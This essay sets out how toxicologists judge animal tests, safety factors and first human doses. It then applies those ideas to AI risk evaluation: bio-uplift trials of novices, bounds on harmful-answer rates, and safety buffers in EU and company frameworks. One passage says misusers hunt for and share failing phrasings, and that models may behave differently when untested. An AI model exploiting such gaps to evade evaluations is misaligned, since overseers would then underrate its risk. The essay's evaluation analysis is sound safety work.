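The critics' ratios are probably too low, because their data leave out the drugs that animal tests stopped. Bailey and colleagues used only marketed drugs. They accept in their 2015 paper that drugs that looked highly toxic in rodents are under-represented, and that this makes it virtually impossible to gauge what animal data contribute.

This kind of selection can make a good test look poor. Suppose, as an invented example, that an animal test catches 90 of 100 harmful drugs and clears 84 of 100 harmless ones, for an inverse ratio of 8.4. If companies abandon nine in ten of the drugs that fail, the drugs that reach people include 19 harmful ones, 10 of which had clean animal tests, and about 86 harmless ones, 84 of which had clean tests. A researcher who saw only these drugs would calculate an inverse ratio of about 1.9, close to the critics' figure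 for rats. The real distortion may be smaller, since companies continue with many drugs that cause some toxicity in animals at high doses.

The 70 percent example also misapplies the median ratios, which describe single kinds of side effect, to whole drugs. If a drug damages the kidneys in dogs and the liver in people, the dog test counts as clean for the liver. The test failed to predict the liver damage, but it did show that the drug was toxic.

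A more recent industry study nevertheless supports the critics on the main point. In *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, Liu and Fan (2026) of Johnson & Johnson compared records for 7,565 drugs, including some that never reached the market. They found that most inverse ratios were close to 1 for broad classes of side effect and below 3 for individual side effects, although clean results were more informative for a few individual effects, such as shrinkage of the testicles. Their data have a similar gap, because they include only drugs with at least one reported side effect in both animals and people. They also had to estimate how often an effect was absent in both animals and people, because nobody checks every drug for every effect.

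Other data give different answers. Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019), in *Animal to human translation*, reviewed 121 publications and found that agreement between animal and human results ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They judged the risk of bias to be high and observed that neither side of the animal-testing debate routinely refers to all the evidence. In one older data set they discuss, tests in rats and dogs together detected 76 percent of human toxicity and were clean for 72 percent of harmless drugs, which gives an inverse negative likelihood ratio of 3. With that ratio, a clean result would raise the probability that a drug is harmless from 70 percent to about 88 percent.

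The evidence supports fairly well the view that we can learn little from a clean animal test about whether a drug that has already passed other screening will cause a particular side effect. It doesn't show that animal tests are useless, because a positive result can be much more informative. In the critics' own data, the median likelihood ratio for a positive result was 28 in dogs and 253 in rats, though it varied enormously between side effects. Much of the benefit of animal testing may come from drugs that companies abandon before anyone takes them.

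### Deaths in early trials

In 1993, several people died in a trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis. Bailey and Balls count these among the unexpected deaths in early human trials, along with one death in a later trial of the drug BIA 10-2474. The FDA acknowledges in its plan to reduce animal testing that some compounds that appeared safe in animals have been lethal in human trials.

Animal tests can miss a harm partly because animals break drugs down differently than people do. According to Bailey and colleagues, one family of enzymes probably helps process more than 90 percent of drugs. A small change in one of these enzymes can alter which drugs it acts on, and the amount of one of them differs by as much as 25-fold between some species. A person may therefore be exposed to a toxic breakdown product that barely forms in a rat.

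Deaths like these show that animal tests produce false negatives, but to calculate a detection rate, researchers would also need to count the dangerous drugs that the tests stopped. Bailey and Balls add that tests without animals would have detected the danger of fialuridine, but researchers established this only after the deaths, when they knew which drug to examine. To show that such a test is better, they would have to run it on many drugs without knowing the outcomes, and count its false alarms as well as its misses.

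The industry's defence has a similar weakness. Some defenders argue that animal tests must work because so few people die in phase 1 trials. Bailey and Balls reply that these trials typically give small doses to 6 to 12 closely monitored people, so few would die even if the animal tests were poor.

Critics often point out that more than 90 percent of drugs that seem safe and effective in animals never win approval. The FDA attributes these failures to problems with safety, effectiveness or both. If a drug harms nobody but fails to treat the disease, its clean toxicity test was not a false negative, so clean toxicity tests are wrong far less often than the 90 percent figure suggests.

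### Novices at the laboratory bench

Evaluators usually use written questions as a stand-in for testing whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Until then, developers could cite models' poor scores on such benchmarks as evidence of safety. Once scores were high, they needed to know whether the models could also help a beginner do the physical work.

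Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

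The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

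Some results suggested that the models helped with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate for 21 of them.

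Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They planned this analysis after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Both intervals happen to have an upper end of 2.62, but this doesn't mean that one analysis confirmed the other, because they estimate different quantities. The first is about finishing all three core tasks, and uses only the nine people who did so and the 144 who did not. Its method would capture the true ratio in about 95 percent of repeated trials. The second is about a single typical task, including ones that nobody in the trial attempted. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio lies inside this interval.

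### A fourfold gain on the computer

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used models from the same period and found a large effect. The researchers, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

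The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since Zhang and colleagues label its interval that way. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a much larger gain than any in the Active Site trial. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare them.

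The type of task probably explains much of the difference. The choice of models can't explain it, because participants in both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, among others. On a written problem, a novice can sometimes succeed by copying a model's answer. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so some novices would have scored higher if they had copied more. At a laboratory bench, the novice also has to handle equipment and judge by eye whether the work is going well. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to do the physical steps.

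Only one of Zhang and colleagues' eight task sets showed no gain from AI, and in that one both groups received a scientific paper containing the key method. This suggests that on some of the other tasks, much of the models' help came from finding information that a novice would struggle to find alone.

In this case, the computer tasks exaggerated how much AI would help in the laboratory. A substitute test can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, as the first test of GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws did. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 28 percent with AI, and the best model alone scored 21 percent. Testing the model alone would have underestimated what it and a user could do together, although a few participants had found some of the questions online, which may have inflated their scores.

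### What the laboratory trial should have changed

Before the trial, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. One of the people who ran the trial wrote in a METR post that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

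The trial justified lowering estimates somewhat. If the AI group's true success rate had been 27 percent, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the rate is 11.5 percent. The trial is therefore strong evidence that models from mid-2025 did not make a quarter of beginners competent at laboratory work within eight weeks.

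The non-significant result is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. A non-significant result was therefore 64 percent likely if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95 percent likely if it had no effect. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling a probability of about 40 percent. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had 73 percent power to detect, the figure falls to about 22 percent. These calculations use only the fact that the result was not significant.

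Whether the trial counts as reassuring depends on how large an effect would be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers choose this size before the study, recruit enough people for 95 percent power, and claim safety only if the data rule out an effect that large. The Active Site interval rules out the paper's example, a fivefold increase in performance, but it would not meet the limit of 1.8 that FDA once set for the heart risks of diabetes drugs. A fivefold increase seems too lenient a limit for biological weapons, where even a doubling of the number of capable people could matter.

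A stricter limit would require a much larger trial. Researchers would need roughly 440 people in each group to have 95 percent power to detect a doubling of the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team over a year. METR thinks the need for skilled staff is a greater obstacle than the money, and that adding another model costs little once researchers have recruited the participants.

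The participants' use of the models is another reason for caution. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have identified a problem from a photograph. Poor use may not explain the result, because people who used the models more, or who uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But these comparisons were among beginners, so they provide little evidence about somebody with months of practice, or about software built on top of the models for laboratory work.

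The trial also tested models that are now old. Developers released four new leading models while it was running, and today's are far more capable. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster benchmarks that developers run before each release. Some models would then be in use before a trial had tested them. METR accepts this only if the developer can still strengthen the safeguards afterwards, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

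### From test prompts to real use

The upper bound on the rate of harmful answers after a clean test, such as 0.1 percent after 3,000 harmless answers, applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 1 percent of real requests are in a language the testers left out, and the model gives harmful answers to half of them. The real rate is then at least 0.5 percent, five times the bound, even if the testers' statistics are correct.

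To extend the bound to real use, a developer needs an argument about how test requests differ from real ones. One way is to divide requests into kinds and compare how common each kind is in the test and in real use. If no kind is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, the real harm rate can be at most ten times the test rate, and a bound of 0.1 percent becomes 1 percent. This argument holds only if the test includes every kind of request and the model answers each kind the same way when it isn't being tested.

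Drug researchers can often argue that a trial's rate of side effects should roughly apply to later patients if they resemble those in the trial in age, illness and other medication. Patients also don't try to trigger side effects. Someone with a rare vulnerability to a drug usually doesn't know about it, and one patient's bad reaction doesn't make the next patient's more likely.

People who want to misuse an AI model look for its failures. If they find a phrasing that makes the model fail but appears in only one in a million ordinary requests, they can use it in every request and share it with others. The rate at which the model fails for them can therefore exceed any fixed multiple of the rate measured in testing. To address this kind of misuse, the developer has to show that skilled people searched hard for a way to make the model fail and did not find one, which a low average rate of harm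 cannot show.

AI could also make a few users much more capable without changing the average much. Suppose one novice in 20 could finish the core laboratory tasks with AI but not without it. The success rate would rise from 6.6 to 11.6 percent, and a trial the size of Active Site's would miss the change more often than not. Yet those few people matter most for security. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

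Some conditions of the trial made success easier than it would be in real misuse, and others made it harder. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But participants could work only during the sessions, could not ask another person for help, and had to stop after eight weeks. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more, so the trial's success rates could be higher or lower than those of real attempts.

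Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how well safe stand-in tasks predict performance on other tasks that resemble the dangerous one. They would accept a stand-in that explains more than 25 percent of the variation in performance on similar tasks not used to fit the prediction. This is a low standard, because nearly three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. They also propose using benchmark scores to predict how much a new model would help people, instead of repeating a full trial for every release. To make such predictions for laboratory work, researchers would need results from several trials with models of different abilities. The Active Site trial provides only one data point, because it gave one group access to many models at once.

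## How do toxicologists turn a dose without observed effects into a safe limit?

Toxicologists take the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animals and divide it by a safety factor, usually 100, to get a daily limit for people. Regulators began doing this for food additives in the 1950s and still do. The starting dose depends partly on how the researchers designed the study, and the factor of 100 was largely a guess when toxicologists first proposed it.

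### From an animal study to a daily limit

Toxicologists usually start from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) of an animal study. For each kind of harm, they compare every dose group with the controls and find the highest dose without an observed effect. The lowest of these doses becomes the study's NOAEL, so that the limit covers the most sensitive kind of harm. The next dose up, where an effect appears, is the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL).

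*Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) was written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food. It includes a worked example that uses body weights from a National Toxicology Program study with ten animals in each group.

| Dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Average weight | Difference from controls | p-value |
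|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3 g | | |
| 8 | 26.0 g | −1.3% | 0.31 |
| 25 | 25.7 g | −2.6% | 0.17 |
| 76 | 26.3 g | −0.2% | 0.47 |
| 215 | 25.0 g | −5.1% | 0.029 |
| 419 | 20.8 g | −21% | under 0.001 |

The difference first becomes significant at 215 mg/kg, so the NOAEL is 76. Suppose that lower weight is the most sensitive effect and that the animals received these doses every day for about 90 days. EFSA's current defaults are in Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*. With them, the calculation goes like this:

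1. Divide 76 by 10, in case people are more sensitive than the animals. This gives 7.6.
2. Divide by 10 again, because some people are more sensitive than others. This gives 0.76.
3. Divide by 2, because the study was much shorter than a lifetime. This gives 0.38.
4. Round to one significant figure, which EFSA allows if it changes the result by less than 10 percent. The limit is 0.4 mg per kg of body weight per day.

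An adult of 70 kg could therefore take in 28 mg a day, and a toddler of 12 kg could take in 4.8 mg.

The NOAEL also depends on judgement. Some toxicologists dismiss a small but statistically significant change as harmless and choose a higher dose as the NOAEL, while others treat a small increase in harm as real even if it is not statistically significant, and choose a lower one. Hardy and colleagues mention ractopamine, a veterinary drug on which EFSA and an international expert committee reached different decisions.

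### Where the factor of 100 came from

Lehman and Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed a safety factor of 100 in 1954. According to Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, a joint committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization endorsed it in 1957 as an arbitrary figure to use unless there was evidence against it. The committee meant it to cover differences between species, the much larger number of people than test animals, the variety of human diseases, the difficulty of estimating how much people eat, and the possibility that additives make each other more harmful.

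Between the 1970s and the early 1980s, toxicologists reinterpreted the safety factor of 100 as 10 for differences between species multiplied by 10 for differences among people. The factor stayed the same, but it no longer included an allowance for combinations of chemicals. In 1981, an international committee on pesticides said it left combinations out because they were unlimited in number and there were very few data on them. It did not argue that the factor was already large enough to cover them.

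The toxicologist Renwick later divided each 10 into two parts. One part is for toxicokinetics, meaning how much of the chemical reaches the tissues and how long it stays there. The other is for toxicodynamics, meaning how strongly the tissues react to it. An international chemical safety programme adopted a modified version in 1994, and EFSA still uses it:

| | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Combined |
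|---|---|---|---|
| Animals to people | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Differences among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

Renwick had little data, mostly on medicines, and admitted that it would have supported a factor of 10 for species differences in toxicokinetics alone. He chose values that multiplied to 100 so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". The data therefore did little to test whether 100 was the right total.

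Splitting the factor is still useful because toxicologists can replace one part when they have measurements for a particular chemical. If people and rats have the same amount in their tissues after the same dose, the 4 becomes 1 and the overall factor falls from 100 to 25. If people have eight times as much as rats, the 4 becomes 8 and the overall factor rises to 200.

The European Chemicals Agency instead adjusts for body size first. Small animals process most chemicals faster for their weight, so the agency divides the dose by 7 for mice, 4 for rats or 1.4 for dogs, and then by 2.5 for any remaining differences from humans. The combined species factor is 17.5 for mice, 10 for rats and 3.5 for dogs. A flat factor of 10 is therefore about right for an average chemical tested in rats, but probably too small for one tested only in mice.

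### Extra factors for gaps in the evidence

EFSA prefers to ask for better data, but this is often impossible for contaminants because no manufacturer is applying for their approval. Toxicologists can then apply further uncertainty factors.

| Gap in the evidence | EFSA's extra factor |
|---|---|
| The study lasted about 90 days | 2 |
| The study lasted about 28 days | Case by case, for example 6 |
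| Every dose had an effect | The ratio between neighbouring doses |
| Important kinds of study are missing | No default; experts decide |

If a study tested 10, 30 and 100 mg/kg and found harm even at 10, the toxicologist would divide by a further 3. Bennekou and colleagues recommend this only when the benchmark dose, described below, is not available. They advise against it if the study had only one dose or if the lowest dose already produced the maximum effect, because such studies don't show how quickly the harm fades at lower doses. Other agencies have used fixed factors for this step, such as 10 at the US Environmental Protection Agency and 3 at the European Chemicals Agency.

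The factor of 2 for a 90-day study is small because longer studies usually don't find harm at much lower doses. In one comparison of pesticides, the NOAEL from 90-day rat studies was on average 2.5 times the NOAEL from long-term ones. Part of the difference arose because researchers kept the chemical's concentration in the feed constant. Young rats eat more for their weight than old ones, so the average dose was 1.7 times as high in the short studies. A later analysis of 2,200 rat studies found similar NOAELs in studies lasting from 2 to 104 weeks. EFSA does not use the factor for chemicals that build up in the body, because a short study could end before they reach a harmful level.

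When toxicologists have good human data, they drop the factor for differences between species and usually divide the dose by only 10. In the United States, a 1996 law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to consider an additional factor of 10 for children, unless the science supports a different one.

### How a weaker study can give a higher limit

The main criticism of the NOAEL is that a study can miss an effect because it has too few animals, as with the tumours in the standard rodent study. Suppose a chemical damages the liver in 4 percent of animals at 10 mg/kg, 20 percent at 30 mg/kg and 60 percent at 100 mg/kg, and that undosed animals are healthy. In a study with 50 animals per group, about ten will have liver damage at 30 mg/kg, which is statistically significant, so the NOAEL is 10 mg/kg. With ten animals per group, only about two will have damage at that dose, which is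 not significant (p = 0.24), so the NOAEL is 30 mg/kg and the company that ran the smaller, cheaper study gets a limit three times as high.

The NOAEL must also be one of the doses the researchers happened to choose. In the body weight study, they tested no doses between 76 and 215 mg/kg. If they had also tested 150 mg/kg and found no significant effect, the limit would have been almost twice as high.

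A substance may still have an effect at its no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Hardy and colleagues calculated how much harm the data could not rule out at the NOAELs of several substances that regulators had already assessed. They measured extra risk, the increase in the share of animals affected divided by the share of controls unaffected. If 20 percent of controls and 28 percent of dosed animals have a disease, the extra risk is 8 divided by 80, or 10 percent. At the NOAEL, the upper bound on extra risk ranged from about 3 percent for thyroid changes caused by the pesticide spinosad to 30 percent for spleen changes caused by the fungicide flutolanil.

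These are upper bounds, so the true risks may have been much smaller. But when a toxicologist divides such a NOAEL by 100, part of that factor may only make up for harm the study missed, instead of adding protection. The problem is common. In about 800 data sets from the National Toxicology Program's cancer studies, the median upper bound at the NOAEL was close to 10 percent.

### The benchmark dose

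EFSA has preferred another starting point since 2009. The benchmark dose is the dose that a fitted curve estimates to cause a small effect of a chosen size. Toxicologists calculate it in five steps:

1. They choose the size of effect. Hardy and colleagues recommended 10 percent extra risk for harms that an animal either has or does not have, and a 5 percent change for measurements such as body weight.
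2. They fit several mathematical curves to the results from all the doses, including the controls.
3. They find the dose at which each curve reaches the chosen effect.
4. They calculate the range of doses that fits the data, preferably by averaging across the curves and giving more weight to those that fit better.
5. They take the lower end of this range, called the BMDL, and divide it by the same safety factors as a NOAEL.

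In a made-up example from Hardy and colleagues, the curve puts the average measurement in undosed animals at 8.7. A 5 percent increase would raise it to 9.14, and the curve reaches that value at a dose of 21.5, which is the benchmark dose. The lower end of the range, 18, is the starting point for the limit.

Basing the limit on the lower end of the range gives a company that wants a high limit a reason to run a good study. With more animals, the range narrows and its lower end usually rises towards the benchmark dose, which allows a higher limit. With fewer animals or erratic results, the range widens and the limit falls. Under the NOAEL, the same company could benefit from running a poor study.

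The benchmark dose method does not always give a stricter limit than the NOAEL. For the body weight study, the BMDL is 170 mg/kg, more than twice the NOAEL of 76. The curve uses data from all 60 animals, while the NOAEL comes from comparing two groups of ten at a time. At 76 mg/kg, the two-group comparison can rule out only a weight loss larger than 4.7 percent, but the curve can rule out one larger than 1.3 percent. In another study, which looked for blocked stomachs in groups of ten animals, the NOAEL was 450 mg/kg, a dose at which the extra risk could have been as high as 47 percent. The BMDL was 171 mg/kg, so the NOAEL would have led to a limit 2.6 times as high.

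Some toxicologists have argued that a BMDL needs a larger safety factor than a NOAEL because the BMDL allows for a small effect. Hardy and colleagues seem right to reply that a NOAEL does too, although nobody states how large the effect might be. They add that the two starting points are about equal on average.

The benchmark dose still depends on choices, such as which curves to fit and how large an effect to accept. If the data are very poor, the curves may differ so much that the BMDL is of little use. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) revised EFSA's method so that toxicologists can also include what they already know from earlier studies about the kind of harm. Both versions of the guidance recommend changing the standard designs of animal studies, which date from when everyone used the NOAEL. Testing more doses,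 with fewer animals at each, would often show the shape of the curve better.

### Does dividing by 100 protect people?

It is hard to say whether a factor of 100 is large enough, because regulators have never agreed on how much protection they want. The World Health Organization defined an acceptable daily intake as one that appears to carry no "appreciable risk" over a lifetime, but did not put a number on that risk. Martin and colleagues use a target proposed by the risk researcher Hattis and others, which requires 95 percent confidence that fewer than one person in 100,000 in the general population would suffer even a minor harm.

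The tenfold factor for differences between species is too small for some chemicals. For each of 61 cancer drugs, researchers compared the dose that killed a tenth of the animals with the highest dose that patients could tolerate. The animal dose was more than ten times the human dose for 37 percent of the drugs in mice, 19 percent in rats and 3 percent in dogs. These results are a poor guide to food additives, however, because doctors usually inject cancer drugs, the patients are already very ill, and a lethal dose is not directly comparable with a tolerable one.

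The other half of the factor, for differences among people, is more controversial. Critics point out that people's responses to a chemical can differ by far more than tenfold. Dourson, Ewart and colleagues (2021), in *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells*, report a debate in which Dourson called this objection a misconception. He agreed that people can differ by a factor of hundreds, but argued that the calculation starts from a dose near the sensitive end of the range, not from the most resistant person, so a factor of 10 has less of the range to cover.

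This answers the simplest version of the criticism well, but Hattis and colleagues had already allowed for it. They started from a dose that affects 5 percent of people, divided it by 10 and estimated how many would still respond. The result was nearly 8 in 100,000 for a typical chemical and about 2 in 1,000, or 200 times the proposed limit, for chemicals to which people's sensitivity varies more. These estimates assume that sensitivity follows a smooth bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which nobody can check so far out in the tail.

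Some groups don't fit on one smooth curve. Newborn babies clear many chemicals slowly, and the 3.16 for toxicokinetics is too small for about 30 percent of chemicals in the first two months of life. Some adults inherit a weak version of an enzyme that breaks down drugs. For one such enzyme, toxicologists would need a factor of up to 52 to protect 99 percent of these adults, though the body can sometimes clear the chemical in another way. Varshavsky, Rayasam and colleagues (2023), in *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility*, conclude that the default factors do not protect the whole population. They recommend a larger factor for human differences, and separate factors for stage of life and for exposure to other chemicals and stresses such as poverty.

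Renwick described the two tens that make up the factor of 100 as adequate rather than worst-case values. This history gives little support to defenders of the factor, who often argue that it is very cautious because it multiplies two worst cases. Several studies have combined the estimated differences between species and among people, and found that the total exceeds 100 for anywhere from under 5 percent to nearly 40 percent of chemicals tested in rodents, depending heavily on the assumed distributions. Martin and colleagues consider 15 to 20 percent the best estimate for rats. Most people may take in much less than the limit, so these chemicals are not necessarily making people ill. Still, the factor is roughly adequate for most chemicals rather than a guarantee of safety.

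EFSA kept the factor of 100 in its 2026 guidance but recommended that an international group of experts review the basis for it. Regulators worldwide use the number, so EFSA did not want to change it alone.

### Six volunteers and a clean monkey study

Drug companies also use the NOAEL to choose the first dose for people. On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The antibody activates T cells, a kind of white blood cell, by binding to a molecule on their surface called CD28. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg a week for at least four weeks without adverse effects. The men received 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times less.

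They fell ill within minutes. Their T cells released a flood of cytokines, the signalling molecules that cause inflammation, and several of their organs began to fail. All six were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, a review of such drugs. They all survived, some with permanent injuries.

The company had checked that the monkeys were a suitable test species. The antibody attached to monkey T cells about as well as to human ones. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the part of CD28 outside the cell was identical in 25 monkeys and in people, although some scientists had suspected a slight structural difference after the trial. But human T cells reacted to the antibody, while monkey T cells did not show the rise in calcium that normally accompanies activation.

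*TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* offers a likely explanation. In people, most of the cytokines come from effector memory T cells, which have already been exposed to an infection and can respond quickly. Monkey T cells of the main type involved lose their CD28 as they turn into effector memory cells, so the antibody had nothing to bind to on those cells. Laboratory mice would not have revealed the danger either, because they live in conditions too clean for them to develop these cells. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, adds that researchers probably underestimated the role of the other end of the antibody, which binds to different receptors.

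If this is right, testing more monkeys or using a benchmark dose would not have helped. When toxicologists apply a safety factor, they assume that animals and people respond in the same way but at different doses. The monkeys lacked the response that injured the men, so their NOAEL, even divided by 500, gave almost no information about the dose at which that response would begin.

The investigators also made the outcome worse. Attarwala writes that they dosed the men at short intervals and gave the sixth man the drug after the first had begun to react. If they had waited, they would probably have injured one person instead of six. The monkeys had also shown a moderate rise in some cytokines, which could have been a reason for more caution.

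Several patients died in a trial of fialuridine, although animals had tolerated doses a hundred times as high. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting human doses, attributes the difference to a transporter, found only in people, that carries the drug into mitochondria, the parts of the cell that produce energy.

### Starting from the lowest dose with any effect

After the TGN1412 trial, European regulators told companies to consider a different starting point, the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). This is the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, harmful or not. Researchers estimate it from all the available evidence, including tests on human cells that measure, for example, how much of the drug attaches to its target at each concentration.

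For TGN1412, the two methods give very different answers. Sims, in slides published by the European Medicines Agency, estimates that about 0.001 mg/kg would have occupied 10 percent of the CD28 molecules. This is a hundredth of the dose the men received and a 50,000th of the monkeys' NOAEL. Attarwala writes that the company had used the MABEL approach as well as the NOAEL, but that is hard to reconcile with so high a dose.

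The current rules are in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which took effect in 2018. Companies should calculate the NOAEL and the MABEL, and estimate the dose at which the drug begins to have its intended effect. Healthy volunteers should normally start below that dose. A company can base the first dose on any of the three figures, depending on how uncertain it is about the drug's target and the relevance of the animals, and it usually applies a safety factor as well. *Beyond Body Weight* says the rule requires the MABEL for high-risk biological drugs, but the 2017 text allows more judgement.

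The company must also justify its choice of animal. The guideline warns that a very similar target in animals and people does not necessarily mean similar effects. Assuming that it did was the mistake with TGN1412. The safety factor depends on how new the drug is, how steeply its effects rise with dose, whether they are reversible, and how well doctors could detect harm in time, so it has no fixed value such as 100.

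The MABEL is useful because it is based on an effect researchers can observe in human cells, rather than on an absence of harm in animals. It can still be wrong if cells in the laboratory do not behave as they would in the body. TGN1412, for example, had passed laboratory tests on human white blood cells before the trial. An estimate based on how much of the drug binds to its target avoids part of this problem, because the drug can bind even when the cells do not react.

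A low starting dose also makes a trial longer. If the investigators had started TGN1412 at 0.001 mg/kg and tripled the dose each time, they would have needed five increases to pass 0.1 mg/kg, with a pause to check the volunteers before each one. The delay matters little for healthy people, who gain nothing from the drug. For patients with a severe disease, the first doses might be too low to help, so under the guideline a start far below the effective dose may not be appropriate.

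## Can a safety margin be set for AI capabilities?

Toxicologists divide a dose by 100 partly because the animal study may have missed something and partly because people may be more sensitive than the animals tested. AI developers have similar reasons to keep a safety margin, a gap between the capability they measure in a model and the level they treat as dangerous. Testers may have missed some of the model's ability, and users may later find ways to get more out of it. European rules already call for a margin, but there is no agreed size or unit for it.

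### A required margin without a number

Companies that sell the most advanced general-purpose AI models in the European Union can sign a voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

The margin appears in Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks. For each such risk, a company normally defines tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leaves a margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty:

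- The model's capabilities may improve after the test.
- The test may have underestimated the model, as similar tests may have done before.
- Users may get around the safeguards.

Measure 4.1 requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but gives no figure or method. The company must describe its margins in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, and state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office can therefore compare margins between companies if they state them in comparable terms.

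### Buffers in the companies' frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) creates a margin by setting an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level, the company's name for a capability threshold. The alert threshold should flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company calls the gap between the two thresholds a safety buffer but does not give its size. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

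When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind may update the threshold instead of strengthening safeguards if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Toxicologists do something similar when they replace part of the factor of 100 with measurements for a particular chemical. Outsiders can check those measurements if the toxicologists publish them, but they cannot tell whether a company refined its buffer or simply shrank it unless the company publishes its old and new thresholds.

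Anthropic once set a sixfold safety margin, the "scaling buffer" in its first policy, from 2023. A review from October 2024, reproduced in the policy's online history (Anthropic, 2026), found that the company's tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

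Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, relied on regular retesting. A model needed a full assessment if it was far enough ahead of the last model assessed, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below.

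The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, contains no numerical margin. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own.

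In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had cyber capabilities at the "Critical" level, the higher of the two in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out a capability keeps a kind of safety margin, but its size depends on how much doubt the company will tolerate. The margin may also give little warning. OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, from evaluations run over the previous few days.

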